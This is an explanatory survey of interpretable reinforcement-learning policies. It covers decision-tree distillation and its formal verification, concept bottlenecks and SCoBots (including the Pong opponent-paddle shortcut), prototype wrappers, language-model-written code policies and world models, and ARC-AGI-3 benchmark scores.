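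Some Atari results were also better than the average. In *ReShap* (2026), a distilled tree matched its networks almost exactly on Ms. Pac-Man and kept 98.9% of one network's return on RoadRunner. On LunarLander, trees kept between 46% and 82% of the return, depending on the network they copied. Linear regression did far worse there, with returns as low as −1,471% of the expert's, because small errors accumulated, as Ross and colleagues described, until the craft crashed.

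### When a tree stops being readable

The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted show how quickly decision trees can grow. In Toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 5 | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | 21 | 21 |
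| HalfCheetah | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Continuous actions, as well as the number of inputs, make HalfCheetah hard for a tree. The actions are forces on several joints, and a tree can only approximate a smooth response with many small steps. Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah tree, limited to 1,024 leaves, scored 5,023, or 56% of its teacher's return. On Walker2d, a walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the teacher 3,917.

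Better inputs can keep a tree small. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that steer a team of drones on a grid. Trees on the raw observations chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised agreement to 97.9% at the same depth. For bridge maintenance, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports an oblique tree with only one decision node and two leaves that performed comparably to a neural network. An agency could add its own rule to the tree, such as repairing a bridge whenever more than 10% of an element is in the worst condition. An oblique node can contain a long formula, though, so counting nodes makes such a tree look simpler than it is.

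Developers can also prune a large tree. Ringer and Tokic compared three ways to do this. One limits the tree's depth, and another merges branches in which one action already dominates. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node. It then removes a batch of the least visited nodes, runs the policy again, and accepts the cut if the return stays above a limit. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again. On cart-pole, one pruning step of this kind reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss in performance.

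On the continuous version of LunarLander, the tree started with 1,024 leaves and earned 90% of its teacher's return. Its return fell to 52% of the teacher's at 121 leaves but was 78% at 32 leaves, where its score of 206 was just above the 200 that counts as solved. Part of this unevenness is probably noise, because scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 90 to 160 points. Picking the highest-scoring tree from such a sequence will therefore overstate its performance. On most tasks, cutting the tree below a certain size made the return collapse.

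None of these researchers tested how small a tree must be for people to understand it. Ringer and Tokic count leaves and acknowledge that they ran no user study. The best evidence is what practitioners do with their own trees. Farooq and Iqbal's have about 1,800 decision nodes per drone, or 4,200 in a deeper version. They leave the full trees for a computer to check and suggest that people read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes around the branches that lead to collisions. A person can understand the whole of a tree like the one for cart-pole. The Pong tree is readable only one move at a time, and a reader would have to work through all 769 nodes to understand its strategy.

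### Do readable policies cope better with new situations?

Several studies between 2018 and 2021 reported that policies written as short programs kept working in situations where networks failed. If so, that would be a reason to prefer such programs even if they scored somewhat lower. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four of these studies in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* and found that much of the gap came from how the original teams had trained the networks.

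One task is a racing simulator, TORCS. A typical program for the accelerator has a single condition. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, the program targets an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise 0.40. In both cases it adds 3.97 times the current gap to that target, 0.01 times the sum of recent gaps, and 48.79 times the drop in engine speed since the last reading. In the original study, such programs finished four tracks not used in training, while the networks crashed on all four. However, the networks were faster on the tracks they were trained on.

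Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with this reward at each step:

β v cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track, and d its distance from the centre line. With β lowered from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed less attractive, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track, and 76% and 69% of those finished the two unseen tracks. Only 4 of 15 learned to finish the harder training track, but all four also finished both unseen tracks. So caution explains much of the programs' success, although the unseen-track results exclude the many networks that never learned to complete a lap.

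In Karel, a robot moves around a grid, and policies learned on a small grid are tested on one of 100 × 100 cells. The original networks that saw the whole grid scored almost zero on the large one. The programs saw only the cells next to the robot. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow view plus its own last action, it scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks at the larger size, compared with two for the programs. Both the network and the programs failed the fifth task.

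The last action matters because the robot's narrow view doesn't capture the full state. A robot going up a staircase can see exactly the same cells as one going down, and only its memory of the last action distinguishes the two cases.

The results were closer on the third task, getting out of a tight parking space. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 test cases, but the networks solved slightly more on average (18% against 16%), and both averages are too low for real driving.

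So ignoring irrelevant inputs is what helped in Karel. Short programs do this automatically because they have room for only a few inputs, but a network can do it too if someone chooses its inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to outperform networks on tasks that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a queue of places yet to visit. In their example, an open maze, a language model generated the winning search program.

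### What a proof about a tree covers

A tree too large for a person to read may still be small enough for a computer to formally verify. Formal verification means proving that a policy has some property for every starting state in a set, including untested ones.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that their 31-node decision tree for toy Pong, which had played perfectly in 50 test games, would never miss the ball. It's enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. The tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, and within a region the ball and paddle move by linear equations. The claim can therefore be written as a long formula made of linear inequalities. A solver searches for a starting state that makes the formula false, and if none exists, the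 claim is proved.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, added one node at the top to override it, and ran the solver again. This time the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. The original network didn't fail from that starting point, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

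Besides the tree, the proof requires a state made of quantities such as the ball's position, because "the paddle misses the ball" can't be expressed simply in pixels. It also requires a model of the environment, here the linear equations of motion. Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for the real Atari game, so they could check only robustness, meaning how far the state can shift before the policy changes its action. The check took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth.

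Kohler and colleagues object that such timings compare two pieces of software as much as two kinds of policy. Their own tests don't settle how much faster trees are to verify, because they cover only small networks, for which verification time rose exponentially with size. Even a robust tree can consistently choose the wrong action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that verifying an agent requires checking how its policy and environment affect each other over time, not just checking inputs against outputs.

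*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses reachability analysis to check whether a tree policy is safe. It starts with a box containing every allowed starting state and cuts it along the tree's splits, so that the tree assigns one action to each piece. It then moves every piece forward one step using the environment's equations, and repeats the process. If no piece leaves the safe region within n steps, the policy is safe for n steps from every allowed starting state. Because the computed boxes are slightly too large, the method can prove that a policy is safe but may also flag a safe policy as unsafe.

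They checked six tree policies that scored almost perfectly on cart-pole. All six were safe for 10 steps, the limit of Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proof, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. One of them drops the pole or leaves the track from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the failure. Pruning could introduce similar failures, because a branch that handles a one-in-eight-million case will look unused and removing it will barely change the average return.

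When a proof failed, König and colleagues traced each violation back to the states that led to it and trained the tree further from those states. On a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start, up from none before the extra training. On cart-pole, the average number of steps covered by the proof rose from 64 to at least 93, but the checker usually ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Checking takes more work as the number of inputs and the size of the tree grow, which also makes the tree harder to read.

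A proof about a distilled tree also doesn't carry over to the network it copies. Farooq and Iqbal calculated a 0.3% chance of collision for their drone trees. The network's chance could exceed this by up to the length of the run times the rate at which the tree and network disagree, or 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound doesn't limit the network's risk. Simulations of the network gave a reassuring 0.2%, but they aren't a proof, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree.

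For the refund agent, the environment's equations would have to describe a payment service and a customer. No specification exists for the customer's behavior, but the service has one, so a developer could prove that a tree never sends a second payment before checking the status of the first, provided the service works as documented.

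## Named concepts and prototypes between seeing and acting

Kohler and colleagues distilled Atari policies that took lists of objects as input instead of pixels. An agent that sees only a photograph or screenshot needs a readable layer between seeing and acting. Designers have tried building this layer from named variables and from example situations.

### The concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named variables through which a prediction must pass. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise the design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, as

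x → c → y

A network φ converts the input x into concept values, and a second function ψ predicts the answer y from those values alone. In the original design ψ is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum. Suppose the refund agent scores a photograph 0.92 for "crack in body" and 0.98 for "matches the order", and pays if 4 × crack + 2 × match − 5 is above zero. The total is 0.64, so it pays. If a person sees that the crack is only a reflection and sets its score to 0, the total falls to −3.04 and the agent refuses.

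Training needs examples that come with both the right answer and the right concept values. It minimises two losses, which a developer can combine as

L = L_prediction(ψ(φ(x)), y) + λ L_concept(φ(x), c)

The first term is low when the final answer is right, and the second is low when the network's concept values match the labels c. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Developers can also train φ first and then ψ.

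In an agent, x is the current observation and y is the next action, so the policy becomes aₜ = ψ(φ(oₜ)). Training usually has no list of correct actions for the prediction loss, so it uses the reward or an expert's choice instead.

A fixed list of concepts will leave something out. Madsen and colleagues describe a variant that adds an unnamed channel beside the concepts, and a loss that encourages the channel and the concepts to carry different information. Any information that passes through the unnamed channel is then part of the residual.

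### From objects to relations to actions

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put two bottlenecks in a row, because success in a game often depends on how objects relate to each other. Their agents, SCoBots, choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with properties such as type, current and previous position, size and colour.
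2. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as the ball's speed or the vertical distance between ball and paddle. People write these functions in advance.
3. An action selector chooses an action from the relations. A small neural network first learns this from rewards, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree.

In one position in the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. People can also guide a SCoBot by deleting concepts they consider irrelevant or by writing extra rewards in terms of the concepts.

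The team compared SCoBots with deep networks that learned from the screen. Both trained with the same algorithm for 20 million frames. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
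| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The unguided SCoBots are the fairer comparison, since guidance gave some agents rewards that the networks never received. They scored higher than the networks on seven games, tied on Skiing and scored slightly lower on Freeway, though the differences on Bowling and Pong are well within the variation between runs. Guidance didn't always help. On Boxing, which Delfosse and colleagues count as a win for SCoBots, the guided version scored well below the network.

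The networks are also a weak baseline. These scores come from a newer version of the games, which repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. On an older version without these repeats, the same kind of network scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix.

More importantly, the SCoBots got their objects from OCAtari, a program that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory, while the networks worked from pixels. The results therefore show that named objects and relations contain enough information to play these games, but not that a readable agent can match a network at perception. The team also simulated a worse extractor by dropping 5% of detections and adding errors of around three pixels to positions. Agents with a neural action selector coped on every game except Kangaroo, but the team didn't test the decision trees this way.

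The trees also depend more than the neural selectors on the designer's choice of relations. When the team removed the relations and left only object properties, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural selectors did worse on one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but an ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a fixed number.

Computing many relations also takes time. Unguided SCoBots needed 12.5 hours of training on average, compared with 10.8 for the deep networks, and they needed 25 hours on Seaquest, which has many objects. Deleting concepts cut the average to 7.6 hours. These times exclude training a detector to find objects in pixels.

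### How the Pong flaw came to light

In Pong, the agent has to hit a ball past the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues traced a decision through an unguided SCoBot's tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The team let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that follows the paddle will therefore usually be in the right place to hit the ball.

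To test this explanation, the team made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The SCoBots had beaten the opponent comfortably in the ordinary game, but now both they and the deep networks did no better than random play. Nobody had known about this flaw, even though Pong is one of the most familiar tasks in the field. The usual post-hoc explanation for such networks, a map of the pixels that matter most, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible basis for playing Pong.

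A network might also fail because a screen without an opponent looks unfamiliar. The team therefore built a second test in which the opponent's paddle stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They cite both tests as evidence against relying on the maps.

The fix was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent without it. The resulting SCoBots could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and their score on the ordinary game did not drop (17.5, compared with 17.2 before). Someone who knew about the flaw could also hide the opponent's paddle while training a deep network, so the readable tree was mainly useful for deciding what to test.

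Corrections through rewards were harder to get right. In Skiing, the team rewarded the agent for approaching the flags it was supposed to pass between, but it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to make it continue down the slope.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The Pong agent's concept "height of the opponent's paddle" accurately represented that height, but the agent used it as a substitute for the ball. Concept leakage is a different fault, in which a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. This can happen because concept values are usually scores between 0 and 1, and the exact score can encode more than a yes or a no.

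Suppose the shop's staff used to refund a cracked kettle only if the photograph also showed the original box. A developer trains a bottleneck with one concept, "crack in body", on 100 old claims, 25 of each kind:

| Photograph | Score for "crack in body" | Staff's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Crack, box visible | 0.9 | refund |
| Crack, no box | 0.7 | refuse |
| No crack, box visible | 0.3 | refuse |
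| No crack, no box | 0.1 | refuse |

When rounded to 0 or 1, every score correctly shows whether the kettle is cracked. But a rule that gives a refund when the score is above 0.8 reproduces all 100 decisions, while a rule based only on whether there was a crack could get at most 75 right, so the score also encodes the box. The concept loss does little to prevent this. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss for a cracked kettle is 0.36 at a score of 0.7 and 0.11 at 0.9, and the gain in predicting refunds can outweigh that difference.

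One test for leakage is to round the scores before they reach the final rule. Here, rounding lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. The drop alone doesn't prove leakage, because a score of 0.7 may reflect real doubt about a faint crack, which rounding also removes. A more direct test is to take only photographs with the same true label and check whether the score predicts something else about them. Among the cracked kettles, the score always correctly predicts whether the box is visible. Without leakage, it would do no better than chance.

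A developer can also replace the score with the true value and check whether the decision changes. For a cracked kettle without a box, changing 0.7 to 1 turns a refusal into a refund, even though the model was already right about the crack. Leakage therefore undermines corrections as well as explanations, because a person who confirms a correct finding can change the decision without knowing why.

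Training the two parts separately prevents the prediction loss from pushing extra information into the concepts. SCoBots do this, and their relations come from fixed formulas. The concept scores may still carry extra information, however, because the network may give lower scores to photographs without a box even when the prediction loss doesn't affect it.

### Who labels the concepts

Someone also has to supply the true concept values for training. Labeling 20 concepts in each of 100,000 frames requires two million labels, which takes about 1,100 hours at two seconds per label. As an agent's policy improves, it also reaches new situations that labels from early training may not cover.

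In a simulator or a game, software can often read the values directly, as OCAtari does. SCoBots also need fewer labels because they compute relations with formulas, so only the objects and their properties have to be identified. Delfosse and colleagues point to detectors that learn to find objects without human labels. Replacing OCAtari with one of these detectors after training lowered the agents' scores, but Delfosse and colleagues report that Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, improved performance by using such detectors during training.

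Madsen and colleagues automated the labeling for text. Their system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A developer could similarly label an agent's frames with a model that reads images. The bottleneck would learn that model's mistakes as well as its correct labels, so people would still need to check a sample of the labels.

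### Example states around a trained agent

Prototypes need far fewer labels, because a person only has to choose a few typical situations. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, which fits around an already trained agent. For a simulated racing car, the prototypes are states that represent turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking, according to the project's description, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*.

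Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out how the wrapper works. It keeps the trained agent's encoder, the layers that turn a state into a list of numbers z, and discards the final layer that turned z into an action. For each action i and prototype j, a small learned layer converts z into a new list zᵢⱼ, and the wrapper uses ProtoPNet's formula to compute its similarity sᵢⱼ to the prototype's list. The strength of each action is then

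aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

People set the weights Wᵢⱼ as well as the prototypes. Suppose "turn right" has a weight of +1 for steering and "turn left" has −1. If the current state has a similarity of 2.1 to the first and 0.4 to the second, the steering value is 1.7, and the car turns right. Training adjusts only the small layers, to make the wrapped agent copy the original's actions.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compares PW-Net with the original agents and with the paper's own version of PW-Net, which chooses the prototypes automatically. This version groups the encoder's outputs by action, learns a central point for each group and uses the real state nearest that point as the prototype.

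| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Atari Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| LunarLander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |

PW-Net kept nearly all of the original performance, apart from a modest loss on Pong. However, people chose the prototypes only for Car Racing and Pong. In the other four tasks, a fixed procedure supplied them, because each state is a list of physical quantities and a person can't easily tell which states are typical.

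Earlier attempts to learn prototypes did less well. Borzillo and colleagues tested a version of PW-Net that learned its prototypes and weights together, and it scored 112 on Car Racing, about half the original agent's score. Their own design, which starts from clusters of states and lets actions share prototypes, scored 219. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) also found that prototype policies for energy storage performed better with prototypes based on human experience than with learned ones.

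PW-Net's similarity scores determine what the wrapped agent does, but they don't fully explain the original agent, since the two chose the same action in Pong about 89% of the time. *ProtoX* uses prototypes as a post-hoc explanation, and the original agent still chooses the actions.

The wrapper still relies on an encoder that people can't interpret, and a whole state is a coarse explanation. If a PW-Net matched a Pong screen to an "up" prototype, the reader would see the ball and both paddles in each picture but couldn't tell which of them produced the match. With a PW-Net, the flaw that the SCoBot's tree exposed could easily have stayed hidden.

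### What the user studies measured

Kenny and colleagues tested whether PW-Net helped people calibrate their trust in an agent, trusting it when it was likely to succeed and doubting it when it was likely to fail. They report better trust calibration and task performance with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or no explanation.

Vamshi and Yang ran a separate study with two groups of 25 people. Each person saw 20 driving scenes and rated how safely the car would behave. One group saw the automatically chosen prototypes, and the other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. The groups gave similar ratings for the ten ordinary scenes, in which the car drove safely. The car failed in the other ten scenes, which had new road types or red obstacles, and the group with prototypes rated its safety more accurately in those scenes.

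But the car failed in every unfamiliar scene and drove safely in every familiar one. Someone who distrusted it whenever the road looked different from the prototypes would have done well at predicting failures without understanding how it chose its actions. Including unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely would have helped to distinguish this understanding from distrust of unfamiliar roads.

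A later MIT system, CW-Net, uses named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" to explain a self-driving car's planning. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a study of 99 people found that CW-Net improved their predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. It is still unknown whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

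None of these systems operates a website or a desktop program. A web page could be easier to turn into concepts than a road because its code often identifies buttons and text boxes, so software could extract "refund button, enabled" without analysing pixels. But someone would still have to decide which relations matter. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts don't yet represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. A refund agent would need concepts for a customer's changing story as well as for the buttons.

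## Policies and world models written as readable code

A language model can draft a program to perform a task, then revise it after each run to correct its errors. Once the program works well enough, the developer disconnects the model, and the program chooses every action. This resembles distilling a network into a decision tree, as Bastani and colleagues did, but a program can also contain loops, named functions and searches through possible moves. Some rules that would require thousands of nodes in a tree can therefore be written in a few lines of code.

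### How AutoHarness writes a program

The ordinary code around a language model, called its harness, passes observations to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and often blocks actions that the environment forbids. In a Kaggle chess competition, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash were due to illegal moves.

People usually write harnesses by hand. At Google DeepMind, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write its own for 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Each program has two main functions. One reads the board and proposes a move, and the other reads a board and a move and returns "legal" or "illegal". The system improves them by searching a tree of programs, in which each new version branches off from the one it revises:

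1. Choose a version to revise. The choice is partly random but favours versions that have made a high share of legal moves.
2. Run that version in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping at an illegal move or a crash.
3. Give Gemini the code and up to five of the failures, with the game's error messages.
4. Add Gemini's revision to the tree. If the old checker accepted the illegal move, Gemini revises both functions. If the checker rejected it, Gemini revises only the function that proposes moves.
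5. Return to step 1 until every move is legal or time runs out.

The team removed lists of valid moves from the games' text so the programs couldn't copy them. The search took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess.

The finished code can be used in three ways. As a filter, it proposes several legal moves and the language model ranks them. As a verifier, it checks each move that the language model proposes and asks for another if the move is illegal. As a policy, it chooses every move by itself. Only the policy is a glass box, because with a filter or verifier the language model still chooses among the legal moves, and the code shows only why other moves were illegal.

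With the verifier, Flash won 56% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38%. In test runs, the programs' own moves were legal in all 145 games. The verifier was less reliable with Flash's moves, letting some illegal ones through in 7 of 16 one-player games. These made up 3.4% of moves in the sliding-tile Fifteen Puzzle. One possible reason is that the search had tested the verifier on moves the program itself proposed. Developers who rely on such a verifier to limit an agent's actions should therefore test it on the agent's own moves.

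### Pure code against larger models

To produce complete policies, Lou and colleagues changed how the search scores each version. A version gets 0 if it makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's final reward, between 0 and 1. This search took 89 rounds on average.

On 16 one-player games, the resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-High and 0.707 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. They beat GPT-5.2-High on three games, lost to it on five and tied with perfect scores on the other eight. The table shows the games where their scores differed.

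| Game | Pure code | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The programs' lead depends on Peg Jump, a solitaire game in which 22% of GPT-5.2-High's moves were illegal. Without that game, GPT-5.2-High would be ahead by 0.872 to 0.861. All three of the programs' wins came in games where planning several moves ahead helps. Their worst loss was in Bandit, where the player has to find out by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. Textbook algorithms for this kind of problem are only a few lines long, so the search probably missed a better program.

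The team ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game to save money, but ran the programs 20 times, so the small differences in Blackjack and Sokoban mean little. Running GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640, while the finished programs cost almost nothing to run. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these results don't show how pure code would compare with today's best networks.

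The programs are also much narrower than a network. Each one plays a single game, while GPT-5.2-High played all 16. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games whose moves are free-form text or dialogue, such as Mafia. They also didn't attempt pure-code policies for two-player games, because playing them well requires reasoning about what the opponent will do. A refund agent has to handle free-form text and reason about the other person's actions whenever it talks to a customer.

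### A program that predicts the game

A developer can also have the language model write code that describes how the game works, and let a planner choose the moves. Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such code world models in 2025. The language model receives the rules in words, along with records of some games, and writes functions that return the starting position, the legal moves, the position after a given move, and the result of a finished game.

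The planner is usually Monte Carlo tree search, which uses these functions to simulate hundreds of games before each real move. It tries moves that have done well so far more often, then plays the one it has tried most. The language model only has to get the rules right, because the search finds the strategy.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the approach with small OpenAI models. In Connect Four, a planner using one model's code won 29 of 30 games against the same model choosing moves directly. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared the code with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

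If the refund agent used a code world model, a reader could find the lines that predict a double payment after an immediate retry.

### A perfect test score and a losing record

Developers usually accept a code world model once it correctly predicts every transition in a sample of random games, but competent players reach positions that random play almost never reaches. Aguilar Martín built a test case from a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, in which players try to capture the enemy general. Under an added rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive for 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners.

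A model without the rule can pass the usual check with 100% accuracy, because the sample may contain no game that the rule decides. To measure the effect, Aguilar Martín wrote such a model by hand and had a planner use it in 2,400 games against a planner with the full rules. The planner with the incomplete model had a win rate of 0.404, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both planners had the full rules. Models that passed the check but were written by a language model from the incomplete rules did even worse, at 0.345. They probably contained other small errors too.

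The expected harm depends on how likely the check is to miss the rule. If the rule decides a fraction r of random games, and the sample contains N independent games, the chance that none of them reveals the rule is (1 − r)^N. This gives

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

where rarity is r and the play cost is the drop in win rate when the rule is missing, here 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. With a rarity of 0.025, samples of 20 and 100 games give

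0.091 × 0.975^20 ≈ 0.091 × 0.603 ≈ 0.055

0.091 × 0.975^100 ≈ 0.091 × 0.080 ≈ 0.007

These figures are averages over many samples. A faulty model has only an 8% chance of passing a check on 100 games, but if it does pass, the loss is still the full 0.091. Detecting rarer rules requires much larger samples. If a rule decides one random game in 1,000, a sample of 100 will miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 3,000 games.

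But catching the error didn't lead to a correct model. In ten of the language model's 20 attempts, the sample contained a game that the rule decided, and all ten resulting models failed the check. Aguilar Martín then tried to teach the rule by example, including with the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues. After 54 real transitions that showed the rule and 12 rounds of revision, the language model still hadn't added it. When the written rules included it, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

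Testing on competently played games works better than testing on random ones. In a second game, with hidden information, 2,000 random games revealed no error in a model that lost every match. Replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error. But that planner used a correct version of the game, which developers rarely have for real tasks. Reading the code is another safeguard. Someone who knows the rules of the chess-like game could see that the function for scoring finished games returns a draw after 100 moves.

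This is a single-author preprint on small games, and Aguilar Martín designed the extra rule to cause the failure. Six other candidate rules either came up often in random play or had little effect on who won. Rare events with serious consequences may be easier to find outside games. A plausible example is a payment that goes through despite an error message.

### Systematic search on the ARC-AGI-3 preview

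Lou and colleagues gave Gemini a description of each game, but players get no instructions in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

The Foundation ran a preview contest with six games in the summer of 2025. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an entry that used no language model and no training. Their program explores each level as follows:

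1. It divides the screen into single-colour patches and masks anything that looks like a status bar.
2. In games that use clicks, it sorts the patches into five groups by how likely they are to be buttons, based on size, shape and colour.
3. It treats each distinct screen as a node in a graph and records which screen follows each action.
4. If the current screen has untested actions in the most promising group, it tries one at random. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has some. It moves on to the next group only when none remain.

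In the team's own eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, including 16 on the three hidden games. The official entry solved only 12 hidden levels because a bug could trap it in a loop of resets, but still came third. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, random play solved six hidden levels, while an entry that used GPT-4.1 to write Python code had solved five.

A reader can explain each of the program's actions, for example as the nearest untested click, but these explanations cover only the search, not how the game works. The graph may record that one screen follows another but not that a key opens a door. The method also requires that the same action always has the same result and that the screen shows everything relevant. It runs out of time on levels with too many possible screens.

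### Frontier models on the full benchmark

The full benchmark, released in March 2026, penalises this kind of exhaustive search. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a typical first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the system takes a actions, the system's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the testers stop a system at five times the human number. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

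The preview ranked entries by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. It had three hidden games, while the full benchmark has 110, so scores from the two aren't comparable, although researchers sometimes compare them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives 13% as the best AI result on ARC-AGI-3, which is the preview winner's 12.58% rounded up. The best score when the full benchmark launched was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The test had become much harder, so the lower score doesn't mean that AI systems had become worse.

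Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

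The two harnesses differ in what Astra can keep between turns. The first, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, carries forward only the notes Astra chooses to write. These are compact but readable. One gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player is carrying anything and which way they are facing. The second harness also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, and compresses long conversations. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. Some of that gap may come from the compression, but Astra did much better when it didn't have to put everything it needed into readable notes.

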